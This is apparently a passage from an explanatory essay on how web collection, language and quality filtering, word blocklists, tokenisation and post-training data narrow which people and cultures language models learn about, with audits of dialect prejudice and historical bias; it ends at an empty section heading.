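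A shared tendency to answer yes when unsure would produce the same pattern. A list of questions whose correct answer is usually no would also produce it, because it gives more chances to answer yes by mistake. A general tendency to say yes can't fully explain the pattern, because Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to say no when it was unsure whether a script runs from left to right.

The answer key also has mistakes. Fukui, who built it with help from a language model, concedes that an expert could reasonably classify Mongolian and Manchu as religious, since people copied Buddhist scriptures in both. Other entries are wrong. The key lists Arabic and hiragana as scripts without diacritics, though Arabic uses them for short vowels and hiragana for voiced consonants. It also lists Egyptian demotic as not written from right to left, though it was. All four models were right in those cases. The unequal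 token counts are well established, but the inherited stereotypes need to be tested against a key that specialists have checked.

### Is a training corpus an archive?

Some researchers treat the corpus itself as an archive. In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) call pretraining datasets "informal archives". They argue that with both archives and datasets, a few people select cultural material that many others will rely on for knowledge, and that filtering a dataset closely resembles archival appraisal. Datasets can also preserve web pages. The C4 dataset comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and so many copies exist that its pages are unlikely to disappear, even if the original websites do. A special issue, *AI & Archives*, covers what its editors cautiously call an "archival turn" in AI research.

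Archivists have long complained about loose use of the word "archive". An article for the American Historical Association quotes Solon Buck, the second Archivist of the United States, who in 1945 called it a fallacy to suppose that a single document could be an "archive". Caswell complains that humanities scholars write about "the archive" as a metaphor and ignore what archivists have learned from real archives. In archival studies, a record is a lasting trace of an activity and can serve as evidence that the activity took place. A rent book is a record in this sense, but most published books are not, and presumably neither are most web pages.

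The comparison between archives and training data is weakest on provenance. Archivists keep each creator's records separate and in order, because a document's context helps a reader judge how far to trust it. Developers instead merge millions of sources, delete duplicates and shuffle what is left. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets have little or no information about where their contents came from. A historian reading a colonial report can find out who wrote it and for whom, and read it with suspicion. Pretraining only trains a model to predict the next token, so the model can learn about authorship only from clues in the text.

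The comparison with archives adds little to an explanation of why people are missing. Calling the sample skewed explains as much, and a good deal of the loss happens in actual archives, where no metaphor is needed. The comparison is more useful for deciding what to do. Trouillot's point that different silences need different remedies applies directly. A developer can restore pages that a filter removed, but if administrators wrote everything that survives about a people, collecting more of those records will enlarge the corpus without making it fairer. Caswell also describes recent archival work that treats the people in a record as its co-creators, with rights over who may see and use it, an idea that has no place in sampling theory.

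Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarises Frances Corry of the University of Pittsburgh as arguing that archival ideas shaped "Datasheets for Datasets", a scheme for documenting where training data came from. Corry adds that archives could in turn learn from AI researchers how to explain a collection's background to users.

Archivists still disagree about neutrality, however, as Jaillant and colleagues describe. T. R. Schellenberg, whose 1956 manual remains influential, held that a record's value exists independently of the archivist, who only has to recognise it. Caswell and others reply that every archivist appraises from a particular position and should say what it is. Developers face the same question when they decide which web pages are good enough to keep.

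## How collection, filtering and training narrow the record

The second premise of the argument is that developers narrow an already uneven record when they decide what to collect for a training corpus and what to throw away. In the best-known account, published in 2021, Bender and colleagues reviewed the steps then in use and argued that every one of them favoured people with the dominant views in their society. They reasoned mostly from how the tools worked, and noted that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's filter removed. Researchers have since measured several of these steps, and the results support parts of the account and complicate others.

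### Who posts, and what a crawler finds

People without internet access write nothing online, and those who have it contribute very unequally. Bender and colleagues cited a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8–15% were women or girls. These figures are old and cover only two websites, but both sites had unusual influence on OpenAI's training data. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2020, it used such pages, along with Wikipedia and books, as its standard of good writing for GPT-3.

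Harassment also affects who keeps posting. Bender and colleagues described research finding that Twitter suspended some people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts up. People who leave a site after such treatment write nothing more there for developers to collect.

A crawler then finds pages by starting from a list of known addresses, downloading those pages, and adding the links on them to its list. Common Crawl's original list came from volunteers in 2008, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). If a village newsletter links to 40 websites and none of them links back, a crawler that starts at the newsletter can find all 40, but one that starts at any of the 40 may never find the newsletter. As an example of sites with few incoming links, Bender and colleagues gave blogs in which older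 people discuss age discrimination.

Collecting only popular links concentrates a corpus much further. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined an open copy of GPT-2's training data and found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post were the top sources.

Bender and colleagues went further, concluding from this evidence that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the general population. The surveys don't establish that, because they show who posts, not whether those people hold such views. In one 2016 survey, 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative.

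### Sorting pages by language

Developers usually sort pages by language early on. Software estimates how likely a page is to be in a language such as English, and developers choose a cutoff. For the C4 dataset, the cutoff was a probability of 0.99.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested how such cutoffs affect different people. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used those pages to work out where the owners were, what they did for a living, and whether they were individuals or organisations. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. One language filter, CLD2, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe.

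Part of the gap came from subject matter, since 29% of the East Asian sites were in a category dominated by product and equipment listings, which scored badly everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four language filters after the researchers adjusted for topic. They found two reasons. The software sometimes misclassified English pages as another language because the pages contained unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Other pages were in two languages, but the software gave each page a single score, so a Hong Kong restaurant's page with a bilingual menu could fail both the English and Chinese tests.

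CLD2 removed only about 5% of all pages in this test, so the loss was smaller than the ratio of 2.4 suggests. But the researchers had already excluded any page that another language filter rated less than 50% likely to be English, so the test left out the pages that such software misjudges most. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

The largest effect of sorting by language is a deliberate increase in the share of English. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the training data developers have released or described is often at least 90% English, citing GPT-3 and a 2024 paper on Meta's Llama 3 as examples. At that share, there is at least nine times as much English as text in all other languages combined, compared with about 0.7 times as much in Common Crawl. They also note that developers increasingly train powerful models on large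 amounts of Chinese, though this does not help speakers of languages such as Javanese.

### What counts as good writing

A quality filter is a rule or classifier used to decide which collected documents stay in the corpus. Developers have good reasons to use one, since much of the web is boilerplate, stray code or pornography, and filtering can produce better models with less computation.

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit from unsorted Common Crawl pages. The classifier learned which words were typical of each group, without anyone having to define quality, and scored every new page by how closely it resembled the first group. A low score reduced a page's chance of entering the corpus. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), this filtering and the removal of duplicates reduced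 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3%.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit the purpose because they all do much the same job, and a school's location can be matched with census data. The researchers estimated the effect of each of the following differences with the others held constant, using one analysis for schools and another for opinion articles:

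| Difference | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 17 points more adults with a degree | +1 |
| House prices twice as high | +1 |
| Four times as many students | +1 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |
| Article about a presidential election instead of food | +35 |
| Article about sport instead of food | +25 |
| Article twice as long | +9 |
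| Article uses words such as "I" or "you" | −5 |

Small effects can add up. The estimates put a school of 2,000 students in a city where houses cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees about 14 points ahead of a school of 250 in an entirely rural county where houses cost $100,000 and 15% have degrees. That is a real disadvantage, but the rural students could more than make up for it by writing about the election instead of the cafeteria. The school characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools, and the advantage of public schools doesn't fit a simple explanation based on wealth.

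The classifier's scores were also a poor measure of quality in the ordinary sense. It gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below amateur fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues found the same sensitivity to subject matter. When they discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, their version of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' websites, while CLD2, the language filter, removed 1%. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on quality filters. Organisations lost more of their pages to nearly every filter than individuals did, and many of these pages were short, repetitive product lists. The researchers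 had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editors.

These results suggest how a filter can disadvantage a group without containing any information about groups. The classifier has weights for words and phrases, and none for categories such as rural teenagers or home inspectors. But those weights favor certain subjects and styles, and people in different places and jobs write about different things.

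Another kind of filter uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a small language model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid\text{preceding words})\right)$$

Perplexity is the training penalty from the wedding example, averaged over a document and exponentiated. If the model gives every word a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. CCNet, a widely copied pipeline, trained one small model per language on that language's Wikipedia and removed documents with high perplexity. Ziems and colleagues argue that this effectively filters out minority dialects and small languages. But CCNet sets a separate threshold for each language, so a small language doesn't necessarily lose a larger share of its pages than English does. Which pages survive still depends on what a small group of Wikipedia editors wrote about and how they wrote.

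### About 400 forbidden words

The makers of C4 also discarded every page that contained any word from a list of about 400 "bad" words. The list was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where blocking a word does far less harm than discarding a whole page. Bender and colleagues observed that most of the entries related to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and white supremacist terms. They predicted that the list would reduce the influence of websites by and for LGBTQ people, since it included words such as "twink" that gay men use about themselves.

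Dodge and colleagues tested this by rebuilding C4 without the list. The version without it had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, and the filtered version had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The discarded documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the others 427, which is what one would expect from a rule that allows no exceptions. If a fraction $q$ of words are on the list, a document of $n$ words has a probability of

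$$1-(1-q)^n$$

of containing at least one. With one listed word in 10,000, a document of 427 words has a 4% chance of removal and one of 1,400 words has a 13% chance. In a community that uses listed words ten times as often, perhaps because it has reclaimed a single slur, the shorter document's chance rises to 35%.

Only 31% of a sample of 100,000 discarded documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. In a smaller sample that the researchers read themselves, 36% of the discarded documents that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore removed a lot of ordinary writing about gay people, although most of what it removed in that sample was the offensive or sexual material it was meant to exclude.

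The researchers also used software to sort documents by dialect. The last column below is a calculation from their figures:

| Most likely dialect | Removed by the list | Share of C4 | Share without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Other | 7.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

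The difference between 42% and 6.2% is the most striking result in these audits, but African American English would still have made up only about one document in 900 without the list. Earlier steps, or the software's limits, must account for nearly all of that scarcity. The software learned to recognise dialects from 60 million tweets and census data, but people write differently on web pages. It also doesn't capture the many Black authors who publish in standard English.

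C4 had other rules besides the word list, including ones that deleted lines without final punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. These other rules removed about 700 million of the 1.1 billion documents in the English part of C4's Common Crawl snapshot, more than 20 times as many as the word list did. Google's patent archive supplied more text to the finished corpus than any other website.

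### Newer filters

Developers have since moved towards using language models to judge documents. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining data, evaluated 16 filters, several of which use a language model to rate each document or a smaller classifier trained to imitate such ratings. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a prominent example, FineWeb-Edu. Its developers used Llama 3 to label a sample of web pages for educational content, then trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to select pages totalling 1.3 trillion tokens.

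SmolLM2's developers compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, which was filtered with a different classifier and had more conversational text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests, while those trained on DCLM did better on two tests of everyday common sense. The developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM because it nearly matched the better dataset on each set of tests. Selecting data this way is more defensible than selecting pages that resemble those popular on Reddit, because the developers checked the results. But it also makes a page's value depend on what the tests measure, and an account of how one town celebrates weddings would probably raise none of those scores.

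Stricter filtering doesn't always improve a model. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at later tasks. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) trained a similar classifier on 100,000 documents and found that most toxic content passed through it. The quality filters in that study affected mentions of men most, and the removal of toxic text couldn't explain this. A filter can therefore disadvantage people critics wouldn't expect, so developers have to measure the effect each time.

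The audits also mostly examined filters one at a time, but developers apply several in a row. Lucy and colleagues point out that removal isn't always a loss, because some authors would rather be left out.

### How tokenisation rations space

Splitting text into tokens affects how much of a language fits into a given number of tokens, though it removes no pages. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until it has as many tokens as the developers want. Words in a language that is rare in the sample stay in pieces, because their pairs are not frequent enough to become tokens. A language that earlier filters made scarce can therefore also end up with few tokens of its own.

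Suppose a developer tries to be fair by giving two languages a billion tokens each. If one language takes five times as many tokens to express the same thing, the training data will contain only a fifth as much content in that language. Fukui compared scripts and found that the number of tokens per character differed by up to 31.7 times. Length limits have a similar effect. A rule that drops documents longer than 5,000 tokens would remove long reports in English, but it would also remove much shorter ones in a language that takes more tokens.

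### Post-training

The smaller group of people behind post-training data is also unrepresentative. More than half of the organisations that develop models are in the United States or China, according to Ziems and colleagues, and these organisations usually assemble the instruction data, the prompts and answers that teach a model to follow requests. Alignment data, which typically records which of two answers people prefer, can come from very few people, such as the 28 annotators Peking University hired for its safety dataset. Opening the work to the public doesn't necessarily make the group representative. The annotators for OpenAssistant, a volunteer project with over 13,000 contributors and 35 languages, were 89% male, with a median age of 26. Developers also increasingly have existing models write the examples or choose between answers, which leaves the decisions to whoever writes those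 models' instructions.

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) measured what such data contain. Researchers at the AI company Cohere's research lab used its Command A model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. A sample counted as cultural if it involved, for example, knowledge of customs, shared attitudes, social behaviour that depends on context, or stereotypes. A general category also covered things like local food and currency.

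| Dataset | Purpose | Samples labelled | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Following instructions | 1.5 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Alignment | 62,000 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | None (people's conversations with AI) | 2.9 million | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to subject matter. Mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction samples and 89% of the reasoning samples, but less than 0.1% of the pretraining samples. Their breakdown by subject allows a test of this explanation. If each subject in the instruction data had been as cultural as it was in CulturaX, about 35% of the instruction samples would have been cultural. If the instruction data had instead had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each subject, the figure would have been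 about 26%. The change of subjects therefore explains between a quarter and a little over half of the fall from 65% to 12%. Even within the humanities and arts, the cultural share fell from 88% to 49%.

### More languages, more places

The team added languages to each dataset one at a time, starting with the largest. The number of places mentioned kept rising, but the cultural share soon levelled off.

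Adding a language to a dataset doesn't necessarily raise its share of cultural content, because the new language brings ordinary pages as well as cultural ones. If a corpus has 1,000 English documents, 650 of them cultural, adding 100 Amharic documents, 65 of them cultural, leaves the share at 65%. But the new documents can add places. Of the cultural Amharic samples with an identifiable location, 73% were about Ethiopia, which the English documents may barely have mentioned. Translation doesn't add places, because a mathematics problem about apples has no more to do with Ethiopia in Amharic than in English. How people gathered a dataset mattered more than how many languages it contained. Volunteers around the world wrote Aya, which had a cultural share of 68%.

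Coverage was also uneven among countries that share a language. Of the cultural samples in Spanish with an identifiable location, these were the most common:

| Country | Share of Spanish samples |
|---|---|
| Spain | 31.5% |
| Mexico | 13.5% |
| Argentina | 12.5% |
| Colombia | 4.5% |
| Chile | 4.0% |

Spain has about six times as many samples per inhabitant as Mexico, whose population is more than two and a half times as large. In Portuguese, Brazil has a larger share (74%) than its former colonizer, Portugal (11%), but Portugal still has more samples per inhabitant. These figures show which places the texts describe, not who wrote them.

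### How steady is the funnel?

Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), an article for general readers, describes the narrowing as "a consistent pattern". The narrowing from pretraining to reasoning data is hard to dispute, but the steps between them are less regular. Alignment data had a higher cultural share than instruction data (17.9% against 12.1%), although the paper's text describes it as having even less. That description is correct for the absolute number of cultural samples, because the alignment dataset is much smaller, but wrong for the percentages.

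The word "funnel" is also misleading because the four datasets came from different developers and were not one body of data passing through successive stages. No model in the study learned from all four in that order. Developers also order the stages differently. The K2 Team, for instance, did reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning.

The 65% for pretraining comes from a sample of CulturaX with a different mix of languages from the one developers would use. The team took up to 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, so English made up roughly 12% of the sample, far below its share of the web. Since the cultural share at first rose as the team added other languages to English, a sample with the natural proportions would probably have had a cultural share below 65%. Sampling languages evenly also favours countries with many languages, which may partly explain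 why India was the most common place in CulturaX. It can't be the whole reason, because India also came first in the instruction data, which the team sampled differently.

Annotators did not agree well about what counts as cultural. Three annotators per language labeled 100 prompts in each of seven languages or scripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement about places was mostly much higher. The annotators had to choose between several types of culture, so some disagreements were about the type rather than whether a prompt was cultural. The simple percentages may therefore be more reliable than these scores suggest. But all the prompts came from Aya, so nobody checked the labels on pretraining documents, the source of the 65% figure.

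Some of the labelling rules for borderline cases were also odd. A request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean counted as cultural, whatever the passage was about, but a question about Mount Everest did not. As a result, 95% of translation prompts were labelled cultural, and they made up more than a quarter of all cultural samples in the combined instruction, alignment, reasoning and conversation data.

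Pretraining data may be the wrong baseline. People's own conversations with AI were 24% cultural, so a dataset meant to prepare a model for them has little reason to match the 65% in pretraining data. Measured against conversations, $R$ is about 0.5 for the instruction data, 0.75 for the alignment data and 0.03 for the reasoning data. All three fall short, but the shortage is extreme only in the reasoning data. A later dataset also doesn't delete what a model has already learned. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites, though labels marking cultural content improved a small model's results on two of three cultural tests.

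The audit's most serious weakness is that it may have missed much of the culture in post-training data. The team labelled whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the post-training data, assuming that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer. A long document has more chances than a short prompt to mention something cultural, so this method probably exaggerates the fall in cultural content from pretraining to post-training. A prompt without cultural content can also get a cultural answer. For example, a request for a short story about a wedding could count as non-cultural even if the answer the model learns from puts the bride in white.

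## How data carry past discrimination

The first two premises of the argument concern what a corpus leaves out. The third is that models reproduce both these gaps and the judgements in the text the corpus includes. The judgements need separate treatment because a corpus can mention a group thousands of times and still portray it negatively.

Training data about women doctors, for example, can carry past discrimination in three ways. There may be hardly any texts about them. There may be plenty, but written mostly by men who thought women unfit for medicine. Or the texts may correctly report that nearly all doctors in 1900 were men, at a time when many medical schools refused to admit women. Even though the texts in this last case are complete and accurate, a model that learns from them may still treat "doctor" as a man's job.

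*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) distinguishes two of these faults. Representation bias is error that arises because a dataset contains too little data from some groups. Historical bias is injustice that a dataset carries because the world it records was unjust, even if the sampling was perfect. Hostile descriptions can involve both. The men's prejudice was real in their world, so a perfect sample of their writing would contain it. If women doctors also wrote and nobody kept their work, the dataset also contains too little writing by women.

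More data can cure representation bias and leave historical bias untouched. Suppose people in the north and south of a city repay loans equally often, but a bank's officers have approved 80% of northern applicants and only 50% of southern ones. The bank now trains a model to predict its officers' decisions. If $p$ is the southern approval rate and $n$ the number of southern records, the model's estimate of $p$ has a standard error of

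$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 records, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 40% or 60%. With 20,000 records, it is about a third of a point, and the estimate will be very close to 50%. The extra records have made the model better at copying the officers' prejudice. The bank needs a different kind of information, such as whether applicants would have repaid, but it has none about the people it turned down.

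### Words that keep the same company

A model can pick up an association that no sentence in its corpus states. Word embeddings, a technique that predates today's language models, make this easy to see. They give each word a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which other words occur near it. Words that keep similar company get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used it to measure how much closer a word $w$ is to one set of words, $A$, than to another, $B$:

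$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. In this invented example they have two, which count how often each word occurs near "tools" and near "children":

| Word | Near "tools" | Near "children" | Cosine with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| she | 5 | 12 | 0.969 |
| woman | 8 | 15 | 0.988 |
| he | 12 | 5 | 0.862 |
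| man | 15 | 8 | 0.906 |

The cosine of "nurse" and "she", for instance, is $(3\times5+4\times12)/(5\times13)=0.969$. If $A$ is "she" and "woman" and $B$ is "he" and "man", then

$$s(\text{nurse},A,B)=0.979-0.884=0.095$$

If "engineer" occurs 4 times near "tools" and 3 times near "children", it scores −0.095. This does not require "nurse" and "she" to appear in the same sentence. Multiplying every count by a thousand, as in a far larger corpus with the same proportions, would leave every cosine unchanged.

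Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used a closely related measure to study stereotypes over time. In vectors from Google News, women's share of the workers in an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly its name was associated with women, so much of the association accurately reflected who did which job. Vectors from successive decades of American text also showed attitudes changing. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in the 1910s, and "inhibited" and "passive" in the 1990s. The measure gives the same kind of number for a fact about employment and for a slur, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a census.

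Researchers more often study the output of newer models. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and paid people to mark the themes. Eight of the ten cities with the most cultural descriptions were Western, and nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. African cities had the most economic descriptions. Qadri and colleagues compare this with Western media coverage of Africa, in which outsiders often write about poverty and growth. The contrast is milder than these rankings imply, because 21% of the African descriptions mentioned culture and 20% the economy. Some of it may also be accurate, since Lagos is a commercial centre. The study did not check how each city was described in the training data.

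In a second test, they asked for a city to visit, given an interest such as art or museums. None of the 280 answers named a city in western, eastern or central Africa, and whenever an answer named a city in northern Europe, it was London. As with the white dress, the model may give London only a slightly higher probability than Copenhagen and still never recommend Copenhagen.

### A model of the nineteenth century

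In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) deliberately built a model with historical bias. They trained the model, which has 1.2 billion weights, only on texts from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. The corpus has about 16 billion words, and 37% of its documents are parliamentary or legal. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by 4.99 to 1, and India is mentioned more often than Ireland or Scotland. The researchers left these imbalances uncorrected because a model without imperial assumptions would be useless for studying how people came to hold them.

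Whether the pronoun ratio counts as representation bias depends on what the corpus is compared with. It under-represents women relative to the population, about half of which was female. But it may be a fair sample of what Victorians printed, and another million Victorian books would probably leave the ratio about the same.

To see what TimeCapsule had learned, Grigorian and Yaghoobian plotted fifty words about civilisation and empire on a map, with related words close together. "Progress" appeared near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". On the same kind of map for BERT, a model that Google trained on modern text, it appeared near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The difference is plausible, but reducing vectors with hundreds of numbers to two dimensions distorts distances, so the measure $s$ would have been a more reliable test. BERT and TimeCapsule also differ in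 design, so a better comparison would be with a model of TimeCapsule's design trained on a modern corpus of the same size.

Other results need more caution. Grigorian and Yaghoobian report that "time" lies 2.1 times as far towards "factory" in TimeCapsule as in BERT, and they take this as a trace of industrialisation. But the two models' vectors have no common unit of length, so the figures of 14.15 in TimeCapsule and 6.67 in BERT can't be compared directly. When prompted about a computer, TimeCapsule produced text about an enlarged lung full of pus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian explain this as a chain of associations from calculation through mortality statistics to disease. It seems more likely that the small model drifted into its medical texts, which make up 7% of the documents.

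### Labels that outlive their makers

Institutions also pass on categories. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of photographs that German colonial organisations gathered between 1887 and 1943. Somebody is named in 22.0% of the catalogue records that label the people shown as European, but in 3.5% of those that label them as African. Most of the records in that 3.5% name a ruler or just give a description such as "2 plantation workers".

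This fault is narrower than archival silence in general, because the photographs do show the people whose names are missing. If a library used the records to train software that fills in missing names, the software would have many examples of colonial officials and very few of anyone else. More photographs from the same collection wouldn't help, because the cataloguers never had the other people's names.

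A description can also be slanted without containing an offensive word. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Scottish archive's entry on Susan Binnie Anderson, a doctor. The entry says that, as a young married woman with two small children, "she found it difficult to keep her medical career going". It doesn't mention whether her husband had difficulty continuing his career. A blocklist that deletes pages containing reclaimed slurs would not remove this entry. Havens and colleagues accept that readers may disagree about whether the entry is biased, since Anderson may well have had this difficulty.

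When a model treats museum or archive material unevenly, the cause could be the model or the catalogue. In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) tried to separate the two using 1,500 works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. They used two versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and compared the scores for captions such as "an important masterpiece of fine art" and "a minor, forgettable work of art". If women had mostly made textiles and CLIP gave textiles low scores, a simple comparison by gender would suggest prejudice against women. So the researchers also estimated the effect of gender with medium, century and the picture's proportions held constant.

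| Average score, from −1 to 1 | 534 works by men | 209 works by women |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | −0.0035 | −0.0067 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.0237 | 0.0171 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, with or without the adjustments. Singh and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of fairness, because gender and everything they adjusted for together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. The captions may be too crude to detect anything. CLIP also received only the pictures, so it could have scored women lower only if their gender somehow showed in the work.

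Singh and colleagues are less successful in separating the effect of the model from that of the catalogue. They attribute the variation in scores to the make-up of the collection, but no feature of the collection had a significant effect either. The problem they set out to correct was also nearly absent, since paintings made up 74% of the women's works and 75% of the men's.

The catalogue data also look unreliable. Where the museum's records gave no gender, software guessed it from the artist's first name. On this basis, women made 24% of the fifteenth-century works by named artists, although very few women artists from that period are known by name. A check of 100 artists found 96% of the guesses correct, but many of the fifteenth-century "women" were probably men, perhaps with names such as Andrea, which is a man's name in Italy but a woman's in Germany. Counting men as women would hide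 a difference between the two groups.

The audit excluded 618 works because it could not assign the artist a gender. Singh and colleagues argue that these include much of women's anonymous craft work, and they count 431 textiles, ceramics and pieces of woodwork among them. But by their own figures, only 115 of all 1,500 works belong to the category that includes textiles and decorative arts, and at least 402 of the excluded works must be paintings. Women's work may well have gone uncredited in this way, but these figures can't show that it did.

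### Past decisions as correct answers

Software that learns to make decisions needs examples with correct answers, and the easiest examples to get are past decisions. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 offences a year. Police patrol one of them twice as heavily and make 200 arrests there, compared with 100 in the other. A model that learns from arrests will rate the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as having twice as much crime, and ten more years of records under the same patrols will seem to confirm it. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias, because the model uses arrests as a proxy for offences, which nobody can count directly.

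Removing a group's name from the data often doesn't stop a model from discriminating against that group. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool had marked down applications that included the word "women's", as in the name of a club or college.

For generative models, people's ratings partly determine what counts as a correct answer. Many developers use a reward model, a program trained to predict those ratings, to score a language model's answers during post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models on African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. The reward models generally scored replies in mainstream English higher, even when the user had written in African American English. Such scores push replies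 toward mainstream English regardless of what each user would choose. Some users would choose it, because a machine imitating their speech could sound like mockery.

### Judging people by their dialect

People can face prejudice because of how they write, even when nobody mentions who they are. Linguists have tested people for dialect prejudice since the 1960s with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique for 12 versions of five language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). One of their datasets has 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. The researchers put each tweet and each translation into an unfinished sentence about what a person who says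 such a thing "tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives that could follow.

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.69. Averaging this number over many texts shows which adjectives the model associates more strongly with the dialect. For GPT-4, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

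The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for the first group and 22.8% for the second. Courts don't decide cases this way, but software that screens job applicants does read what they write.

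Training with human feedback changed only what the models said openly. The following figures show how favourable the top adjectives were, from −2 to 2:

| Question about | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans by name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| The writer of a text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they recognise it, but miss less obvious forms such as "Mock Ebonics", in which people parody Black speech online. Such parodies could strongly influence what a model learns about the dialect, since genuine writing in it is so scarce in corpora such as C4. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require counting the parodies in a real corpus.

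Larger models predicted text in the dialect better than smaller ones, but showed more prejudice against the people who wrote it. If scarce training data were the only cause, the models that understood the dialect better should have judged its writers more fairly.

The study's best-known claim is that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in surveys of people, going back to 1933. This claim is less secure because the people in those surveys chose adjectives for a named group, whereas the models described the writers of particular tweets. A fair comparison would need people to judge the same tweets.

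### Retests on newer models

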